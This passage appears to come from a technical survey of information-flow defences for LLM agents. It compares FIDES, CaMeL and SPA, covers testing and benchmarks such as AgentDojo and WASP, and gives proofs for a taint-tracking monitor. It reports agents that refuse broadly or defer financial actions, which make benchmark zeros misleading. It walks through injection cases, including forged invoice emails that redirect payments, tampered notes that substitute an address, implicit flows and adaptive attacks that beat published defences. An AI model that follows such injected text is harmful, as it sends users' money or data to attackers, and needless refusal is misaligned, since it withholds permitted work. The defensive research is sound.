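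The policy that Costa and colleagues tested for payments was looser than this because it checked the label of the decision to send money but not the labels of the arguments. If the planner had asked the quarantined model for the account number as well as the total, that model might have returned the attacker's account from the forged email. The policy would have allowed the payment because the planner had decided to pay without reading any email. FIDES can express the condition that would stop this payment, but someone has to add it to the policy.

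### Decisions that depend on hidden data

Hidden variables work well when the planner can decide the sequence of tool calls in advance. They work less well for data-dependent tasks, where the correct sequence depends on what the data contains. For example, to "pay the usual fee if the invoice has arrived", the planner must first find out whether the invoice is there.

FIDES has an `inspect` tool that reveals a variable to the planner. Revealing an email changes the context label to $U$, and the monitor then blocks the payment. The planner can instead ask the quarantined model for a yes-or-no answer and inspect only that. The answer is still untrusted, so the payment can go ahead only if the firm's policy makes an exception for such short answers.

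A planner can also learn something from hidden data without inspecting it. In Costa and colleagues' example for a simpler version of FIDES, a user asks the agent to add Alice to the Slack channel with the fewest messages. The system hides the text of every message but leaves the lists visible, so the planner can see that one channel is empty and adds Alice to it. The labels miss this implicit flow, so the decision counts as trusted even though anyone able to post in those channels could have changed which one had the fewest messages.

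In another case from the same paper, the outcome depended on the initial labels. A user asked the agent to change a password if any bank transaction looked suspicious. The agent could read the transactions' amounts and dates, which were labelled as trusted, but not the hidden subject lines. It judged a large amount suspicious and changed the password. Costa and colleagues observe that this broke no policy. They had labelled a field as untrusted only if an attack in their benchmark targeted it. But in real life, a stranger who sends the user money chooses the amount and could use it to trigger the same decision.

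### A program written before any data arrives

FIDES goes back to its planner after every tool call. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), has the privileged model write a complete program from the user's request alone. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that the program is in a restricted form of Python and that a custom interpreter runs it. For the bookkeeping task, the program might be:

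```
emails = read_email()
total  = query_quarantined_llm(
             "What total does the supplier's invoice ask for?",
             emails, output_schema=Decimal)
entry  = read_supplier_ledger(supplier)
pay(entry.account, total)
```

An attacker's email cannot add a line to this program or change the order of its calls, because the model finished writing the program before the interpreter opened the inbox. The email can still affect the values the program handles.

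The interpreter therefore tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities. When the program computes one value from another, the interpreter tracks the connection. In this program, `entry.account` comes from the ledger and `total` comes from the inbox through the quarantined model. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments' tags against that tool's policy. A policy that requires only the account to come from the ledger would allow this payment, but one that also requires a trusted total would stop it, as in FIDES.

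These tags correct a weakness in the original two-model pattern. In an example from the CaMeL paper that Willison discusses, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting, and says Bob's email address is in the meeting notes. Under the original pattern, the quarantined model finds an address in the notes, and the privileged model has the document sent there without reading the address. An attacker who can edit the notes can substitute their own address. CaMeL's tags show that the address came from an untrusted file, so a policy can stop the message.

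However, Bob's real address comes from the same file, so it would have identical tags. The policy needs other evidence to tell the two addresses apart, such as a list of addresses the user already trusts. If the address is not on the list, the system can ask the user to approve the message.

Because the program can contain branches, CaMeL can also attempt some data-dependent tasks without showing the planner any data:

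```
if invoice_arrived(emails):
    pay(entry.account, entry.fee)
```

The model wrote instructions for both possibilities in advance, and the interpreter chooses between them during the run. The interpreter must therefore also track implicit flows, and Garby and colleagues found that it could miss such a flow when the program skipped a branch.

Some tasks do not fit into a program written in advance. If the user asks the assistant to do whatever a supplier's letter requests, the model cannot write the steps beforehand because they depend on the letter's contents. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

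### A plan checked before it starts

CaMeL checks values while its program runs, so it may already have taken several actions by the time a check fails. The system in *SPA* checks the whole plan before it calls any tool. Its planner writes the plan once for each request, in a small language with six kinds of step: retrieving a saved result, calling a tool, querying a quarantined model, showing something to the user, choosing between two branches, and repeating steps for each item in a list. The language has no arithmetic or user-defined functions, so the plan shows which values each step uses.

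A verifier then works out a label for every step of the plan. It does not need the contents of the inbox, because the deployer has already labelled the results of `read_email` as low-integrity. In the bookkeeping task, the verifier finds that the total, an untrusted value, would flow into `pay`, so it rejects the plan before the assistant opens any emails.

The same check covers branches and loops. The verifier applies the program-counter label to both branches of a condition, because either could run, so it rejects the fixed-fee payment. In a loop, every step depends on the list the loop goes through. The verifier would reject a plan to pay the fee once for each invoice in the inbox, because a stranger could change the number of payments by sending more invoices.

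SPA's language also rules out the skipped-branch fault found in CaMeL. That fault can occur only when a program sets a variable, such as `hold`, before a branch and may change it inside the branch. SPA plans cannot reassign variables, and a variable created inside a branch does not exist outside it. Skipping a branch therefore cannot affect the value of any variable that a later step reads.

An email can still affect a later step by causing an error. *SPA* specifies that execution stops if a tool fails or a quarantined model returns an answer in the wrong format. Suppose the plan is to extract a date from a newsletter and then pay the rent. If the newsletter causes the extraction to fail, the assistant does not pay the rent, even though the payment uses nothing from the newsletter. The attacker can block the payment this way but cannot change its recipient or amount.

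SPA is coarser than FIDES and CaMeL in that it sets a single minimum integrity level for all of a tool's inputs. The firm cannot require a trusted account number while accepting an untrusted total. To let the assistant pay invoices, the firm would have to lower the requirement for every input to `pay`, which would also let the attacker's account number through. *SPA* names requirements for individual arguments as a possible improvement.

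SPA also keeps labels from one request to the next. When a plan finishes, the system saves each resulting value with its label and a description that later planners can read. The description gives the value's format, what it represents and which request produced it. The earlier planner writes the part about what the value represents before any tool runs, so an attacker's email cannot put instructions there.

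Suppose the user asks on Tuesday to pay an invoice saved on Monday. The description shows that the invoice details exist, so the planner adds a step to retrieve them without reading the account number or the amount itself. That step restores each value with the label it had on Monday, so the verifier rejects a payment to the saved account number.

### What follows a failed check

The designs compare as follows:

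| Design | What it controls | Implicit flows | When a check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal trifecta | The combination of tools an agent has | Not tracked | No check during the run; the developer leaves out one capability |
| Rule of Two | The combination of properties in a session | Not tracked | A human supervises, or the agent starts a new session |
| Taint-tracking loop | Each call, using one label for the whole context | Treats every decision made after reading untrusted text as untrusted | The run stops, or the planner learns that the call was blocked |
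| FIDES | Each call and each of its arguments | Labels decisions based on text the planner has read, but can miss what it infers from the visible structure of hidden data | The planner learns that the call was blocked and can continue |
| CaMeL | Each value in a program | Can miss the influence of skipped branches | The interpreter blocks the call or asks the user |
| SPA | Each value in a plan, with one requirement per tool | Labels branches and loops, but an error can still prevent later steps | The system rejects the whole plan and does not try again |

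If the system tells the planner about a blocked call, the agent may find another way to finish the task. For example, the assistant could not pay the invoice, but it could still tell the user that the invoice had arrived. A planner that an attacker has taken over can also use the message to keep trying other calls. These attempts gain the attacker nothing if the impact table is correct, because the monitor blocks every high-impact call in an untrusted context. But if the firm has wrongly classed a harmful tool as low-impact, repeated attempts make the planner more likely to find it.

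SPA never returns the verifier's decision to the planner. *SPA* argues that the planner could otherwise keep revising an unsafe plan until the verifier accepted it. The drawback is that a single untrusted argument ends the request, even if a slightly different plan would have been safe.

In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) object that ordinary taint tracking can leave an agent stuck for the rest of a run once it has taken in unvetted data. They try to let the agent recover without giving up the check. Their monitor checks each call before it runs, then checks the result before it enters the context. The second check lets the system deal with an untrusted result while the context label is still $T$. In the plain taint-tracking loop, the inbox has already changed the label by the time the assistant finds out that it cannot pay.

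Instead of blocking an action, CaMeL can ask the user to confirm it, as TechSpot describes. The tags can make this request more informative than an ordinary "Allow this payment?" prompt. For the €1,840 invoice, the interpreter has recorded that the account number came from the ledger and the total from an email, so it could ask the bookkeeper to check only the total.

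## How can the rule be tested?

Suppose a tester sends the bookkeeping assistant the forged email and the attacker receives no money. The model may have ignored the email, the monitor may have blocked the payment, or the bank's server may have been down. The result looks the same in all three cases, but only a blocked payment is evidence that the monitor works.

Tests of the rule therefore need to separate three things. One is the model's behaviour, meaning which calls it requests after reading hostile text. Another is the monitor, which should block every call that the labels and the policy forbid. The labels themselves also need testing, because the monitor takes them as given. The main methods test different parts:

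| Method | What it tests | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Checking logs | The monitor, in runs that have already happened | No recorded path leads from an untrusted source to a high-impact action |
| Paired runs | The whole agent, or the model alone if the monitor is off | Changing these particular emails had no effect large enough to detect |
| Replacing the model | The monitor | None of the generated calls got past it |
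| Planting marked text | The labels | Text sent by these routes arrived with an untrusted label |
| Attack benchmarks | The whole agent, and often mainly the model | These attacks did not reach their goals |

### Checking the log

A log checker starts at each high-impact call and traces back through everything the call depended on. In the version below, each event has a number and a list of the earlier events it used. Sources such as emails also have a label, $T$ for trusted or $U$ for untrusted.

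```python
def check(trace):
    events = {e["id"]: e for e in trace}
    breaches = []
    for call in trace:
        if not call.get("high_impact"):
            continue
        queue, seen = [call["id"]], set()
        while queue:
            i = queue.pop()
            if i in seen:
                continue
            seen.add(i)
            e = events.get(i, {})
            label, inputs = e.get("label"), e.get("inputs", [])
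            if label == "U" or (label is None and not inputs):
                breaches.append((call["id"], i))
            queue += inputs
    return breaches
```

The checker reports a breach if it reaches an untrusted source, an event missing from the log, or an event with no recorded origin. The last two conditions follow Shi and colleagues' principle that missing reasons count as low trust.

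Suppose the firm treats every payment as high-impact, and the user asks the assistant to pay a supplier €1,840 and then summarise the inbox. Here are a good run and a bad one:

```
good
1  user's request                     label T
2  read_supplier_ledger               label T   inputs 1
3  pay(account from ledger, 1840)               inputs 1, 2   high-impact
4  read_email                         label U   inputs 1

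bad
1  user's request                     label T
2  read_email                         label U   inputs 1
3  save_note("new bank details")                inputs 2
4  pay(account from note, 1840)                 inputs 1, 3   high-impact
```

The checker returns an empty list for the good run and `[(4, 2)]` for the bad run, which means the payment at event 4 depended on the email at event 2. It finds this dependency even though the account number passed through a note that had no label of its own.

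Now suppose that one of the emails in the good run falsely claims that the payment failed and asks the firm to send it again. The assistant does so, and the log gains one line:

```
5  pay(account from ledger, 1840)               inputs 1, 2   high-impact
```

The checker still returns an empty list because the account and the amount did come from events 1 and 2, and nothing in the log connects the second payment to the email that caused it. A stricter checker could treat each call as depending on every earlier event. It would flag event 5 and still pass event 3, which came before the email. But it would also flag a second payment that the user wanted, and it would still miss any source that was not logged, such as a web page that the ledger tool reads without recording it.

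*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, an auditor that tries to recover such missing links from the full log of a finished run, including the model's written reasoning. It first looks for untrusted content in the arguments of a sensitive call, comparing meaning as well as wording to recognise paraphrases. If it finds none, it removes or replaces the untrusted source and assesses whether the agent would still have made the call. On 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks, NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the flows from untrusted sources to sensitive calls, and 92.1% of the flows it reported were real.

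An auditor that misses about one flow in fifteen is useful for investigating incidents, but it cannot certify that a run followed the rule. Cai and colleagues also report a combined accuracy score (F1) of 0.928 for NeuroTaint and 0.522 for FIDES. That comparison is weak evidence of how well FIDES protects a running agent. In one of their examples, a poisoned search result makes the agent send data to an attacker, and their version of FIDES does not detect the search result's influence. FIDES as its designers describe it would label the decision to send the data untrusted once the planner had read the search result.

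Simple log checks take few enough resources to repeat whenever a developer changes the agent. *AgentTrustCI* (2026) describes a prototype that runs them as ordinary software tests on recorded traces, without calling a model. The prototype checks which tools and parameters the agent used, whether the calls came in a permitted order, and whether details in the final answer appear in a tool's output. Old traces don't show how the agent will behave with a new model or prompt, so the developer has to record new ones after changing either.

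The log also has to be reliable. An agent with write access to its own log could delete the line that records the forged email. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, which reviews 71 works, finds that few systems report logs that would reveal tampering. None of the benchmarks it catalogues evaluates the whole chain from source to action.

### Comparing paired runs

A tester can check noninterference directly by running the assistant twice and changing only the untrusted email. One inbox contains the false claim that the payment failed, and the other contains an ordinary email of similar length. If the assistant makes a second payment only when it reads the false claim, and nothing else differed between the runs, the email influenced the payment, even if the log does not show it.

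The comparison should cover only what the policy protects. If the firm allows an invoice to set the amount, the agent should pay different amounts in two runs with different invoices, so the tester compares the account numbers and the number of payments. *AgentSecBench* (2026), which adapts noninterference into a measurement for agents, also allows for influence that the application permits.

The harder problem is that two runs can differ by chance. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that repeated calls to the same model can give different answers even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove random choice. Irrelevant software details can also change the result. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, ran a small Llama model twice on the same 400 attack cases. They changed only the hash seed, a number in the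 Python interpreter that happened to affect the order in which the agent saw its tools. The outcome changed in 59 cases.

Bounite and Iklassov therefore measure how often two identical runs disagree, and call this rate the floor. Differences between paired runs are informative only if they occur more often than this floor.

Counting disagreements between runs can miss real influence. Suppose the assistant pays twice in 50% of runs with the ordinary email and in 60% of runs with the false claim. Two runs with the ordinary email disagree half the time, because $2\times0.5\times0.5=0.5$. A run with the ordinary email and a run with the false claim also disagree half the time, because $0.5\times0.4+0.5\times0.6=0.5$. The disagreement rate is the same even though the false claim raised the rate of double payments by ten percentage points. The tester therefore has to run each version many times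 and compare how often the assistant pays twice.

The number of runs depends on the size of the effect. Let $p_1$ be the rate of double payments with the ordinary email and $p_2$ the rate with the false claim. A standard approximation for the number of independent runs of each version is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the rates are 2% and 7%, then

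$$n \approx \frac{7.84\times(0.0196+0.0651)}{0.05^2}\approx 266,$$

or 532 runs in all. If the false claim raises the rate only from 2% to 3%, the tester needs about 3,800 runs of each version. An attacker who can send thousands of emails may be satisfied with an effect that small.

The calculation is simpler when the double payment never happens with the ordinary email. If the false claim causes it in 5% of runs, 59 runs with that claim give a 95% chance of seeing at least one double payment.

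Controlling for irrelevant details, such as tool order, also makes a defence's effect easier to detect. Bounite and Iklassov added an artificial defence effect of three percentage points to their data. When they averaged each version over six randomly chosen tool orders, their test detected the effect in all 2,000 repetitions. A standard test on single runs detected it in only 29.5% of repetitions for the agent whose outcomes varied most.

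Paired runs measure how easily an email can sway the model when the monitor is off, and test the whole agent when it is on. But if the model resists most injections, runs with the monitor on will rarely test the monitor itself. For example, if the model requests a forbidden payment in 0.5% of runs, the monitor will have about five requests to block in 1,000 runs.

### Replacing the model with a hostile program

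A tester can check the monitor separately by replacing the model with a small program that can propose any call. The program might copy an account number from the latest email into `pay`, repeat a blocked call with slightly different arguments, or save an attacker's text as a note and retrieve it later.

Running a hostile program in place of the model is a stronger test than running a well-behaved model, because the invariant has to hold whatever the model outputs. A well-behaved model's requests are a narrow and mostly harmless sample of the possible outputs, while the hostile program can request a forbidden action at every step. The program also needs very little compute. Passing this test doesn't show that the real agent can finish its work or that its model resists attacks.

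The substitute also removes the problem of random output. If it makes its choices from a fixed seed, it gives the same output for the same input, so a single pair of runs is enough to show a breach:

```
repeat 100,000 times:
    world = random emails, ledger entries and notes, with labels
    other = world with only the untrusted text changed
    seed  = a random number

    calls_1 = run_agent(world, substitute(seed))
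    calls_2 = run_agent(other, substitute(seed))

    assert high_impact(calls_1) == high_impact(calls_2)
```

The lists compared in the last line contain only calls that ran. The test should compare these calls rather than the monitor's decisions, which could hide a fault in the monitor. The lists should always be identical if the monitor allows no high-impact action after the agent reads untrusted text. If the policy lets an untrusted invoice set the amount, the comparison should leave out the amount.

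The rule can be tested with property-based testing, in which programmers state a condition that should always hold and a tool generates random cases in search of one that breaks it. Hriţcu, Lampropoulos and colleagues (2014) used this method in *Testing Noninterference, Quickly* on simulated computers that attach a label to every number. Their condition protected secrets rather than trusted actions, but the test has the same form. Their tool generated a random program, ran it twice with different secret values, and checked whether the public results differed.

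They then put mistakes into the label rules one at a time and measured how long the tool took to find each. One mistake labelled the sum of a secret number and a public number as public. The equivalent mistake in an agent would be to trust a payment total that adds an amount from an email to one from the ledger.

The simplest generator, which chose each instruction at random, found only four of the six mistakes in the first machine within five minutes. Most of its programs crashed almost immediately, after an average of 0.47 steps. A better generator chose instructions that could run in the machine's current state, so its programs ran for about 11 steps. It found all six mistakes, and the average time to find the faulty addition fell from 83 seconds to less than a millisecond.

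Changing the condition also helped. Hriţcu and colleagues started the machine in an arbitrary state and checked a single step, rather than comparing only the final results of a run. This method found every mistake in a larger version of the machine, each in under 20 milliseconds. Across all their machines, they found more than 45 mistakes. A later computer-checked proof about a variant of the simple machine revealed no mistakes that the tests had missed.

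Testing an agent's monitor requires a similarly careful generator. Random account numbers would mostly produce "unknown account" errors before the monitor had anything to decide, so the generator should use account numbers from the generated ledger and emails. It should also start some runs with untrusted notes already in memory, because a short run may never create any. To find realistic sequences, *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) prompts a language model to list chains of tool calls that a real user might trigger and to explain how each could lead to harm. For the bookkeeping assistant, one such chain might be to read an email, edit the ledger and then make a payment.

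When a random test fails, the tool can shorten the failing case automatically. In the experiments of Hriţcu and colleagues, the programs that exposed one mistake were typically 20 to 40 instructions long, and the tool reduced them to four. Shortening a failing agent run in the same way, for example from thirty tool calls to three, could make it much easier for a developer to read.

The test has to include all the code that runs in the real agent. For example, a random test of the interpreter alone could have run forever without finding the leak through CaMeL's retry loop.

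### Removing one check on purpose

A test suite that always passes may simply be unable to fail. To find out, the developer removes one check from the monitor, runs the suite again, and sees whether any test notices. The planted mistakes in *Testing Noninterference, Quickly* served this purpose. For the bookkeeping assistant, the developer could try these changes in turn:

| Change to the monitor | Test that should now fail |
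|---|---|
| Reading an email no longer changes the context label | The substitute reads an email and then calls `pay` |
| Saved notes lose their labels | The substitute saves an email's text in one session and pays from it in the next |
| The monitor checks `pay` but not edits to scheduled payments | The substitute puts an emailed account number into a scheduled payment |

If every test still passes after the developer deliberately makes notes lose their labels, the suite probably never generates a second session. Disabling a protection is also informative in tests with a real model. If no attacks succeed even with the monitor switched off, the earlier result of zero successful attacks was due to the model, not the monitor.

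### Planting marked text to test the labels

None of these tests can detect wrong labels, because the random test assigns its own labels and the log checker uses the labels in the log without verifying them.

To check the labels, a tester can send the agent data from outside, as an attacker would. The tester puts unusual strings in an email, an attachment, a web form and the subject line of a bank transfer, using a different string for each, then searches everything the agent's tools return. Any value that contains one of the strings should be labelled untrusted. Numbers need the same test. In the FIDES test case where an agent changed a password after seeing a suspicious transaction, a stranger's transfer of €13.37 would have appeared in an amount field that the developers had labelled as trusted.

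A passed test covers only the routes the tester tried. It does not show whether a website will let strangers post comments next month, or whether an employee has already copied a forged account number into the ledger.

### AgentDojo and WASP

Most published results come from attack benchmarks, which run a complete agent on prepared tasks and count how often planted instructions succeed. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks and a smaller set of attacker goals, and it pairs every task with every goal in the same setting, which gives 629 attack cases. For example, in the banking setting, a user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, while an attacker wants it to send as much money as possible to another account.

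After each run, ordinary code checks the simulated bank or mailbox to decide whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker's goal was achieved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too. They report how often the agent completes tasks with and without an attack, and how often the attacker succeeds. The current version of the benchmark has 949 cases, including 560 in the workspace setting and 144 in banking, according to *SecOPD* (2026).

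*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tests browser agents on working copies of GitLab and Reddit. The attacker can write posts, issues and comments but cannot change the sites themselves. The benchmark includes 21 attacker goals, such as deleting a project or changing the user's email address. Each goal is tested with two harmless user tasks and two forms of injection, which makes 84 cases.

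Evtimov and colleagues count separately how often an agent starts to follow the attacker and how often the attacker's goal is achieved. In their 2025 tests, agents started to follow the attacker in 16% to 86% of cases but achieved the goal in at most 17%. The first measure is more relevant to the rule, because an agent that clicks on the attacker's link has already let untrusted text choose its action, even if it then fails to achieve the attacker's goal.

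Kolluri and colleagues reran the WASP benchmark in 2026, counting any diversion from the user's task as a success for the attacker. Unprotected agents were diverted in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the site, while agents with an information-flow monitor were never diverted. The researchers had expected this result because their system hides all posts and issue descriptions from the planner and blocks consequential actions in an untrusted context. The result is evidence that they connected the monitor to the browser correctly. It is weaker evidence about how the system would perform on harder tasks, because none of WASP's user tasks requires the agent to read the hidden text.

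Researchers still use AgentDojo widely in 2026. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), for example, evaluates 13 models on it. But its standard attacks have become too easy to resist. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that they succeed less than 10% of the time against DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no defence. A filter called PIGuard reduced their success rate to zero, but newly generated attacks against the same filter succeeded in 8.2% of cases overall and 13.2% of banking cases.

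Attack success also depends on how much the user's request leaves to the agent. On the banking tasks, AutoDojo's attacks against an undefended Gemini-2.5-Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time for the most open-ended requests and 13.9% for the most specific. A test suite full of precise requests would therefore underestimate the risk to a user who writes "deal with this bill".

Newer benchmarks are meant to cover what AgentDojo leaves out. *StepGuard* (2026) uses both AgentDojo and AgentDyn, which has longer tasks and includes helpful instructions from third parties. An agent that ignores everything third parties write can do well against AgentDojo's attacks, but it will fail tasks that depend on such instructions.

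### Zeros that come from inaction

An agent can also avoid every attack by doing very little. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that simple benchmark tasks create a "false sense of security", because a defence can lower the share of attacks that succeed by making the agent refuse broadly. In the *Render Before Reading* (2026) trials, no attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded under the default instructions, but the agent often put off financial actions when the request lacked detail. The researchers then told it it had enough information to act, so that the test would measure resistance to attack instead of hesitation.

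Bounite and Iklassov found a more extreme case, in which the benchmark reported an attack success rate of 0% when the model's server had rejected every request. Even where they could credit a fall in successful attacks to a defence, the agent called no tools in 35% to 69% of the attacks the defence stopped. They recommend a third verdict, "inconclusive", for runs that failed for technical reasons. Testers can also count the forbidden requests the monitor blocked, because a 0% attack success rate is no evidence about whether the monitor works if it blocked nothing.

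### Attacks fitted to the defence

A fixed set of attacks measures how well a defence copes with attackers who do not know about it. Real attackers can study a defence and adapt to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to each of twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

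The results on AgentDojo show how large the difference can be:

| Defence | AgentDojo's fixed attacks | Fitted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, which marks off part of the prompt | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign, which trains the model to resist injections | 2% | 96% |

PIGuard, the filter that stopped all the fixed attacks in the AutoDojo test, held up better than most, but fitted attacks still beat it 71% of the time on an older model. On a subset of the cases, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants in a public competition collectively succeeded every time.

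One of the twelve defences, MELON, uses a form of paired run to protect a live agent. It runs the model again with the user's request replaced by a harmless one and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs, which suggests that the untrusted text caused them. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about MELON and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked. A paired run compares only two of the agent's possible inputs, and an attacker can look for text that the comparison doesn't flag.

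The twelve defences rely on instructions, training, filters or hidden test prompts, all of which depend on a model reacting correctly to hostile text. None is an information-flow monitor, so Nasr and colleagues provide strong evidence against trusting a low score on a fixed benchmark, but no direct evidence that a monitor fails. A test that replaces the model with a hostile substitute already assumes that the attacker controls the model completely, so better-worded injections add nothing to the test. Testers attacking a monitored agent should focus on wrong labels, exceptions in the policy, and actions wrongly classed as harmless.

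### What zero failures can show

Suppose a tester samples 300 attack emails independently and none of them leads to a forbidden payment. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no successes in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099.$$

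The true failure rate could therefore be as high as about 1%. After $n$ runs without a failure, this upper limit is roughly $3/n$, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such runs. Even if the 84 WASP cases were independent, passing all of them would still be consistent with a failure rate of about 3.5%.

Benchmark runs are not independent, because the cases share tasks, goals and wording. If 300 runs consist of ten attack emails with 30 runs each, the tester has sampled only ten emails. Even if none succeeds, the share of similar emails that would succeed could be as high as $1-0.05^{1/10}$, or about 26%, at 95% confidence.

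The bound also applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as the sample. Suppose that 0.5% of the emails an attacker might write always succeed and the rest always fail. A random sample of 300 would include none of the successful emails about 22% of the time. An attacker does not have to sample at random, and one who finds a successful email can send it to every firm that uses the assistant.

The same arithmetic applies to the substitute model. If 100,000 of its random tests produce no breach, the breach rate among tests it generates is probably below 0.003%. But random tests may never trigger a fault that appears only when a file name contains a particular character, while an attacker who reads the monitor's code can choose such a file name on the first attempt.

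## What can be proved, and about which part of the system?

A proof can cover every run of an agent, including runs that no tester would think to try. A theorem in the February 2026 version of Shi and colleagues' paper appears to rule this out. They argue that no program can decide, for every agent, whether that agent will ever take a forbidden action.

### The halting-problem argument

The argument builds on a result from 1936. Alan Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops. This is the halting problem. Shi and colleagues reason as follows:

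1. Suppose there is a perfect verifier $V$ that correctly labels any agent "safe" or "unsafe".
2. Take any Turing machine $M$ (a simple mathematical model of a computer program) and any input $w$. Write an agent whose system prompt tells it to ignore all outside instructions, simulate $M$ on $w$, and run the forbidden action `DELETE_ROOT` if and only if $M$ halts.
3. Give this agent to $V$. If the answer is "unsafe", $M$ halts on $w$. If the answer is "safe", $M$ runs forever.
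4. $V$ would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so $V$ cannot exist.

The construction needs an agent with unlimited memory that can simulate $M$ without error for as long as necessary. A real language model would make mistakes, and a real agent eventually runs out of steps. With fixed limits on memory and steps, someone could in principle check every run, although there would be far too many in practice. The theorem also concerns a single method that works for all agents, so it does not rule out proofs about particular agents. Shi and colleagues mention one agent that is always safe because it does nothing.

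If the agent from step 2 runs behind a monitor that refuses `DELETE_ROOT`, the deletion never happens, even if nobody knows whether $M$ halts. Proving this requires one fact about the monitor and none about $M$. Bhattarai and Vu state as a theorem that no sequence of model outputs can make a denied action run if the function that authorises actions is deterministic, contains no language model and checks every call. The theorem follows almost directly from these conditions, so the hard part is meeting them.

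Shi and colleagues extend their argument to checks made during a run. An agent might list the files in a folder as a harmless-looking first step towards deleting them, and predicting the later steps raises the halting problem again. But a monitor can allow the listing without predicting what follows, then refuse the deletion when the agent requests it. Shi and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can decide, for every input, whether that input would make an agent depart from its intended behaviour. A taint-tracking monitor doesn't need to decide this, because it treats every untrusted email as if it might cause such a departure.

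Bhattarai and Vu also claim to prove that attackers can always forge a boundary between instructions and data that a model has learned from text alone. This proof is much weaker. It nearly assumes its conclusion, and a classifier that treats all text as data is a counterexample, although such a classifier would have no practical use.

### What a monitor can enforce

In 2000 the computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if it sees each step of a run and can stop the run, but does not know what the program would do next. A policy has to meet three conditions:

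- Each run complies with the policy or breaks it on its own, without comparison to other runs.
- Once a run has broken the policy, nothing it does later can repair the violation.
- Every violation happens at a definite step.

Computer scientists call such policies safety properties. "The assistant never pays an untrusted account" is a safety property, but "the assistant eventually pays every genuine invoice" is not, because however long the assistant has delayed, it could still pay later. Noninterference is not a safety property either, because it compares different runs of the system. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Tether* that their own monitor, which supervises agents that run commands on a computer, has the same limits.

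A safety property can still depend on everything that has happened so far. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor whose rules can refer to the previous relevant event, any earlier event, or a condition that has held since some event. The firm could use such rules to require that the bookkeeper has confirmed this exact payment and that the assistant has not already made it. The monitor needs only a reliable record of the past to check both.

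### An induction proof for the taint-tracking loop

The taint-tracking loop keeps one context label, $T$ (trusted) or $U$ (untrusted), and runs a high-impact call only if the label is $T$. The property to prove is that every call labelled $T$ comes only from trusted sources. A proof by induction shows that a statement holds at the start and that each step preserves it.

For any value $v$, let $S(v)$ be the set of original sources used to compute it, such as the user's request or an email. The label on $v$ is *correct* if it is $U$, or if it is $T$ and every source in $S(v)$ is trusted.

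**Start.** The context contains only the user's request, which is trusted and has the label $T$. Stored data has correct labels by assumption.

**Step.** Suppose all labels are correct after $k$ steps. Step $k+1$ can do any of the following:

- *The model replies.* The reply depends only on the context, so $S(\text{reply}) \subseteq S(\text{context})$, and it takes the context label. If that label is $T$, all the context's sources are trusted, so all the reply's sources are too.
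- *A tool runs.* The result depends on the decision to call the tool, the arguments and the data the tool reads. Its label is the join of theirs. Since $T \sqcup U = U$, the join is $T$ only if every part is $T$, and then every source is trusted. The same holds for anything the tool saves.
- *The monitor blocks a call.* The message "call blocked" depends only on the context and its label, and it takes the context label.
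- *The context grows.* Its new label joins the old label with the result's label, so it is $T$ only if both are.

All labels are therefore correct after $k+1$ steps, and by induction after any number of steps. Since the monitor runs a high-impact call only under the label $T$, every such call comes only from trusted sources. $\blacksquare$

The proof assumes nothing about how well the model reasons or resists attack. But it does use several other assumptions:

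| Assumption | Where the proof uses it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Every source has the right label | At the start and when a tool reads data | The firm trusts the subject lines of bank transfers |
| Tools read and write only what they declare | When a tool runs | The ledger tool also fetches a web page |
| The model's reply depends only on the context, and nobody has tampered with the model | When the model replies | The model's provider adds notes from an earlier session |
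| The code joins labels correctly, and the agent cannot change that code or the labels | At every step | The code drops a label when it combines two pieces of text |
| The monitor sees every high-impact call | In the conclusion | The assistant can also reach the bank through a browser |

The algorithm from Costa and colleagues makes the second assumption explicit. Each tool $f$ has a set $R(f)$ of stored variables it may read and a set $W(f)$ it may write. The loop joins the labels of everything in $R(f)$ and assigns the result to every variable in $W(f)$. If a tool reads a variable missing from $R(f)$, the loop leaves that variable's label out of the join. The fourth assumption has failed in practice. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL treated an untrusted value as trusted once a program had inserted it into a longer string.

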